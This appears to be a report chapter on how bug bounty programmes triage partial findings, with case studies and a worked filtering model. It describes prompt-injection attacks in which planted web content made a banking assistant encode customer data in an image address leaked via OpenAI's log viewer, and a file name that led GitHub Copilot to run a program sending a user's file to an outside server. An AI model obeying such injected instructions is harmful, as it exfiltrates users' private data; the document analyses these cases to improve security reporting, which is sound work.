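The arguments about partial findings all depend on how well triagers read reports. A vendor that pays only for proven harm still needs triagers to notice when an incomplete report points to a serious attack, as some do. Hunters who hold findings back expect triagers to dismiss them. Reporting early protects users only if the report reaches somebody who understands the product, and publication is easiest to defend when a triager closed the report by mistake. Most of the evidence comes from cases that researchers chose to publish, so we can learn more from it about how triage goes wrong than about how often.

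### A leak through OpenAI's log viewer

Developers who build products on OpenAI's models can read past conversations in a log viewer on OpenAI's website. PromptArmor's *OpenAI API Logs* describes how an attacker could steal data through this viewer, even if the product itself had blocked the attack.

PromptArmor built a mock banking tool for checking customers' identities. The tool's AI assistant combined a customer's passport and financial details with material from the web. Instructions planted in some of that material made the model write an image address containing the customer's data. The tool recognised the answer as malicious and did not display it, but flagged the conversation for review. When a developer opened the conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, the viewer loaded the image and sent the data to the attacker.

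The flaw on OpenAI's side of this attack was a partial finding. A log viewer that loads images from any server does no harm until an injection in another company's product produces a suitable image address. The viewer was also an exfiltration channel that OpenAI could close, as Google had closed one in Colab.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2025 | PromptArmor reports the flaw through Bugcrowd |
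| 20 November | PromptArmor sends step-by-step instructions for reproducing it |
| 24 to 26 November | PromptArmor answers questions on three successive days |
| 4 December | Bugcrowd's triagers close the report as "Not Applicable" |
| 22 January 2026 | After PromptArmor publishes, OpenAI reopens the report and says a fix is under way |

Bugcrowd handled the triage, so OpenAI had not seen the original report when it was closed. The decision was therefore made without the vendor's inside knowledge, which is the main reason to report a partial finding early. OpenAI confirmed the flaw after reading PromptArmor's article.

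PromptArmor had followed up four times, so a lack of detail probably doesn't explain the mistake. The company is fairly forgiving, and says prompt injection reports are hard to triage because they often don't fit existing categories. This one was unusual because the stolen data belonged to a bank's customers, the injection occurred in the bank's tool, and only the last step happened on OpenAI's site. A triager looking for a flaw in OpenAI's own product could easily have blamed the tool.

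### Leaked data or invented data

In *URGENT* (2026), independent researcher Adam Uzonyi describes how ChatGPT, during ordinary use, gave him what looked like another person's medical records. He reported this through Bugcrowd, where a reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. Bugcrowd treated a follow-up as a duplicate. After Uzonyi sent another report with a more urgent title, the original was reopened, rated P1 (Bugcrowd's highest priority) and rewarded with $2,000.

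OpenAI confirmed less than Uzonyi believes he found:

| Question | Uzonyi's account | OpenAI's position, as Uzonyi records it |
|---|---|---|
| What did ChatGPT produce? | Another user's health information and file data | Unexpected output that appeared to contain potentially sensitive information unrelated to the conversation |
| Was the information real? | Yes, judging by its detail and structure | Not confirmed |
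| What went wrong? | Possibly a fault in a shared cache or in the search of uploaded files | A technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions", since fixed |

Uzonyi writes in his abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data was authentic, but he writes in his chronology that OpenAI did not confirm this. The chronology is more reliable because it follows the messages on Bugcrowd. Uzonyi also says that no injection was involved, although "prompt injection" appears in the report's title.

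The case still matters for prompt injection because language models can invent convincing personal data. An outside triager who sees a screenshot of a medical record can't tell whether it came from a real patient. Repeating the prompt doesn't settle this, since a real leak may appear only under rare conditions. Uzonyi calls this the "Hallucination Triaging Dilemma". He proposes that nobody should close such a report as "not reproducible" until a reviewer with access to the vendor's logs has searched them for the data.

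He also argues that consistent names, dates and diagnostic codes should prompt such a check. These details are weak evidence of a leak, because a model can also generate a consistent but false record. But searching the logs for an exact identifier should be quick, and a real leak of medical records would be serious enough to justify checking many false alarms.

Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a random code in a test account, because a model has almost no chance of inventing the same code. That doesn't help someone who finds a stranger's data by accident, as Uzonyi says he did.

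### When the vendor points to another safeguard

Sometimes a vendor understands an attack and still closes the report. *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, describes an attack on GitHub's assistant in Microsoft's code editor. Copilot's prompt included the names of files in the open project. Tenable gave a file a name that told AI assistants to read the file and follow the instructions inside. Those instructions made Copilot run a program that sent a file from the user's computer to an outside server. The user only had to open the project, say "hello", and approve some of the actions.

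The attack didn't work every time, and Tenable rated it medium severity. Tenable argued that users might approve actions quickly without understanding them, especially since many projects do need a setup program.

Tenable's report took four weeks to reach anyone who would assess it. Tenable asked GitHub for a contact on 9 July 2025, but GitHub accepted reports only through HackerOne, which Tenable said it could not use. Tenable submitted the report to Microsoft on 6 August, after Copilot Chat's code was published with instructions for researchers to report there. Microsoft asked for screenshots or a video that month, but Tenable didn't see the messages until September. On 3 October Microsoft decided the behaviour was not a vulnerability because it fitted the intended design of Workspace Trust, the same feature that Cursor recommended to its users.

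This was more a disagreement about responsibility than a triage error. In *Raising the bar*, a May 2026 post on its bounty programme, GitHub holds users responsible for trusting the content they choose to give an AI tool, even when that content contains an injection.

That is a workable rule for deciding bounties, but it could lead a triager to overlook what was new in Tenable's report. A programmer who trusts a folder has probably not considered that Copilot might follow instructions in a file's name. Still, Microsoft told Tenable on 22 October that it was sharing the information with its engineers, so the report may have been useful even though Microsoft planned no fix.

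### Platform triagers and ordinary flaws

Triagers also make mistakes with conventional software flaws. In *My 2025 Bug Bounty Stories*, Joshua Rogers (2025), who spent two years handling reports for the browser company Opera, describes several such mistakes he had to dispute.

- **Opera.** Rogers found that any user of a tool for managing server access could give themselves access to every server it managed. Bugcrowd said it could not reproduce the flaw and asked for a video. Rogers suspects that the triager never installed the tool, which requires a database and a login directory. The developer fixed it after Rogers contacted him directly. Opera later classed the report as informational because the tool was out of scope.
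- **Okta.** Bugcrowd closed a report about Okta's login software as not reproducible, although a fix was already public. Okta reopened it and paid $1,500.
- **Vercel.** HackerOne closed three reports of flaws that could crash any server running Next.js, Vercel's web framework. It cited a rule against disrupting Vercel's own service. Vercel reopened the reports and told the triagers to ignore the rule for the time being.

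This is one researcher's very angry account. But Okta and Vercel both overruled the platform, and Opera's developer fixed the flaw, so the reports were not closed simply because Rogers overrated his work. All of these reports described complete vulnerabilities. Triagers probably miss partial findings more often, because they must also imagine the missing step.

### The flood of AI-generated reports

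Triagers' mistakes are easier to understand given how many reports they now receive. In March 2026, Bugcrowd's triage queue grew by 334% in three weeks. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* attributes almost all the growth to poor reports with weak evidence. An AI model can write a convincing report in moments, while a triager may need hours to establish that the flaw it describes doesn't exist. Sophos, a security company that runs its own bounty programme, reports in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* that valid reports were always fairly scarce, but AI has made the problem much worse.

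Platforms and vendors responded with new limits:

| Organisation | Start | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bugcrowd | March 2026 | A 30-day suspension and an identity check after ten consecutive invalid reports; permanent bans for mass submission |
| Apple | June 2026 | A cap on each researcher's open reports, with a 30-day cool-off period |
| GitHub | 27 July 2026 | Lower public rewards, and a limited number of reports from researchers below a set Signal score |
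| Google | 1 October 2026 | No new product vulnerability reports through its open-source programme |

Bugcrowd later required identity checks before anyone could submit to its managed bounty programmes, and limited submissions from accounts with poor records.

GitHub's rules affect partial findings most directly. Since May, GitHub has treated a report as incomplete if the researcher writes that a flaw "could lead to" harm but doesn't demonstrate it. GitHub gives branded merchandise instead of money for findings that have no significant security impact but lead it to change its code or documentation. In July, GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) set fixed public rewards from $250 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026), critical flaws had previously earned $20,000 to more than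 $30,000.

GitHub now reserves rewards at that level for an invitation-only programme. Researchers can qualify with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. Newcomers to the public programme get up to four initial submissions to build a record. With so few, they are unlikely to use one to report an exfiltration channel that GitHub may call incomplete.

Apple's cap became widely known only in August, when the Financial Times reported on the security start-up Bynario. MacDailyNews' *Apple limits bug bounty programs as it struggles to keep pace* (2026) reports that Bynario had used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks. They included a chain that could give an attacker full control of a Mac. MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) reports that Bynario could not submit the chain because it had reached Apple's limit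 after only five reports that year. Apple says researchers can ask for a higher limit at any time, and neither article says whether Bynario asked. Apple has since contacted the company and is reviewing its findings.

Under its bounty guidelines, Apple may also stop processing reports for 180 days from a researcher who repeatedly submits ineligible ones, including theoretical issues and AI findings that nobody has properly checked. More than two such pauses can lead to permanent removal.

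Google paused its open-source bug bounty because, it said, "the vast majority" of the automated submissions were not valid (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). The pause is narrower than some headlines suggested, since Google still accepts some of these reports through its cloud programme. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

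These limits make sense against spam, but they can also punish researchers whose reports are accurate. Bugcrowd rejected PromptArmor's and Uzonyi's reports before OpenAI reopened them, and under the new rules such rejections would presumably count towards a suspension.

The quality of reports can also change quickly. The software project curl ended its bounty on 1 February 2026 after months of worthless AI submissions, then returned to HackerOne in March. In *High-Quality Chaos*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), reported that submissions were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that almost all still involved AI. But 15% to 16% now described real vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before the surge in AI submissions.

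Ending the bounty may have driven away people who wanted quick money. But developers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, so better AI tools probably also contributed. A filter designed in March to screen out worthless reports could therefore be too strict by the summer, although Google's experience in October suggests that not every programme saw the improvement.

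### How a sensible filter discards real findings

A programme might reasonably adopt a filter that misses most partial findings. Suppose it receives 1,000 reports in a month. Fifty describe complete attacks, 20 describe partial findings that could become part of a serious attack, and 930 are worthless. A full check takes two hours, so checking every report would take 2,000 hours, and the team has only 400.

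The team therefore spends five minutes looking for a working demonstration of harm in each report, and fully checks only the reports that seem to contain one. Suppose this lets through 90% of the complete attacks, 10% of the partial findings and 10% of the worthless reports.

| | Complete attacks | Dangerous partial findings | Worthless reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 50 | 20 | 930 | 1,000 |
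| Passed for a full check | 45 | 2 | 93 | 140 |
| Closed after five minutes | 5 | 18 | 837 | 860 |

The quick reading takes about 83 hours and the full checks take 280, which fits the budget. If the team had instead checked 200 reports at random, it would have found about 10 complete attacks. With the filter, it finds 45, so using the filter is clearly better.

The filter finds two of the partial findings, whereas a random check would have found about four. It does worse than chance on these because it selects for the one feature that they lack.

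The team is unlikely to notice that it has closed partial findings. About 97% of the reports it closed were worthless, so a triager who reviewed a few dozen would probably conclude that the filter works well. Checking all 860 would take 1,720 hours, or about 96 hours for each partial finding recovered.

The team would still be short of time if the reports were better. If 155 of the 1,000 reports described complete attacks, similar to the share of real vulnerabilities at curl, and the number of partial findings stayed the same, the filter would pass about 224 reports. The work would take about 531 hours, well over the budget, and the team might respond by making the filter even stricter.

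### Why published cases do not give an error rate

Triage's error rate can't be calculated from the disputed closures because nobody knows how many reports triagers closed correctly, and researchers rarely write about correct closures. Google's 200 or so reports a week add up to more than 10,000 a year. Ten publicised mistakes among 10,000 reports would be a visible error rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could be many times higher if most researchers give up quietly.

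Some researchers may have no choice but to stay quiet about their findings. At one stage, OpenAI allowed Uzonyi to say only that he had submitted a report and received an award. A researcher whose report stays closed may be able to say even less in public without breaking the programme's rules.

The cases also involve different kinds of error, which a single error rate would hide. Bugcrowd's triagers misjudged PromptArmor's report by OpenAI's standard. Microsoft applied its rules to Tenable's report, and the dispute is over whether those rules protect users. GitHub reopened Guan's report after he supplied more evidence, so its first decision may have been harder to get right. A correct decision to close a report can also become outdated when the vendor adds a feature.

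A programme could measure its triage errors by having experts reassess a random sample of closed reports without seeing the original decisions. The experts would need access to the product's code and logs, and should record separately whether the behaviour was real, whether the triager followed the rules, and whether the behaviour could help a serious attack. The programme could then compare these reports with attacks discovered over the next year, since even experts can't predict every missing step that could complete an attack.

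In the invented example, 18 of the 860 closed reports, or about 2.1%, were dangerous partial findings. A random sample of 400 would contain about eight. Finding eight would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9% to 3.9% for the true share, which is precise enough to show that the filter was discarding some dangerous findings. At two hours a report, the review would take 800 hours, so a programme might do it once a year or pay outsiders.

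An easier test would be to submit known partial findings under ordinary researcher accounts and count how many the triagers recognise. This would measure the miss rate directly, but only for the kinds of finding that the programme's staff thought to include.

Platforms could also publish how many reports they close under each label, how many they later reopen and why, with separate figures for closures the vendor never saw. The number reopened would understate the number wrongly closed, because reopening depends on somebody objecting. But the figures would still show whether PromptArmor's experience was a rare accident, and researchers could use them to compare programmes.

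### Giving partial findings somewhere to go

The simplest remedy is an unpaid channel for partial findings. A researcher would describe a specific way for outside text to get into a system or for data to get out, with steps to reproduce it, without having to prove harm. Without a bounty, people would have less reason to send hundreds of AI-generated guesses. But researchers who live on bounties would also have less reason to use the channel, unless a report there protected their claim to a later reward.

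Such a channel need not take much time. Suppose the triagers in the example also used their five-minute reading to pick out reports that demonstrated a new route into or out of the product. If they recovered 14 of the 18 missed partial findings along with 50 worthless reports, and an engineer needed half an hour to check each one, the extra work would take 32 hours. This would bring the total to 395 hours, still within budget. The result depends on whether triagers can recognise a route, which would be harder if AI-generated reports came to include convincing imitations.

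Bugcrowd would probably object, since it argues that people should not spend time on reports that lack a reproducible proof of concept. The two positions are compatible if the proof only has to demonstrate the partial finding. PromptArmor would not have to steal anything from a real bank to prove that the log viewer loaded an outside image.

A programme can also credit the researcher when a later chain uses the finding. Apple already does this in a limited way. A researcher who has shown that part of a chain has security impact can submit that part for a reward immediately, then send the complete chain before Apple releases the fix and have the reward reassessed. The rule would not help a researcher whose injection has no security impact by itself, or one whose chain was completed by someone else.

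Extending credit to those cases would make early reporting more attractive, particularly if the programme kept the original report on file after closing it. It could also encourage people to report every weakness they can imagine, so programmes would have to limit credit to findings that name a specific component and include a working demonstration. When somebody else finds a serious attack, an earlier report demonstrating that the log viewer loads images from any server should earn credit, but one saying only that the assistant may follow hidden instructions should not.

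Specialist triage would address the mistakes in the PromptArmor and Uzonyi cases more directly. A specialist would know that an image can carry data out of a product, and one who worked for the vendor could search the logs for the supposedly leaked data. Vendors could send specialists only certain reports, such as those that allege exposure of another person's data or show a request to an outside server. Bugcrowd already uses AI to detect duplicates, prioritise reports and route them to staff. The same software could send these reports to a specialist, although misrouting a report would have the same effect as wrongly closing it.

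Programmes can also automate some of the checking. Apple hides secret values called Target Flags behind some of its security protections, and a researcher proves they got past a protection by obtaining its flag. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple's baffling bug bounty changes finally make sense* (2026), Apple can validate these reports without a human reviewer. An AI vendor could put similar flags in test accounts and set up its own server to detect outgoing requests, so that a researcher could prove a single step of an attack chain. But this would work only for routes the vendor had already thought of, and OpenAI might never have set a flag for its log viewer.

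Filtering before submission can also reduce the load on triagers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, at least 95% of the findings never became separate reports. Such filtering could still discard partial findings if proof of harm were the only test.

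A vendor that outsources triage could also review a sample of the platform's closures each month and let researchers appeal directly to the vendor's own security staff. Rogers got several decisions reversed only because he could reach someone at the company. PromptArmor needed one person at OpenAI to read its report, which happened seven weeks after Bugcrowd had closed it.
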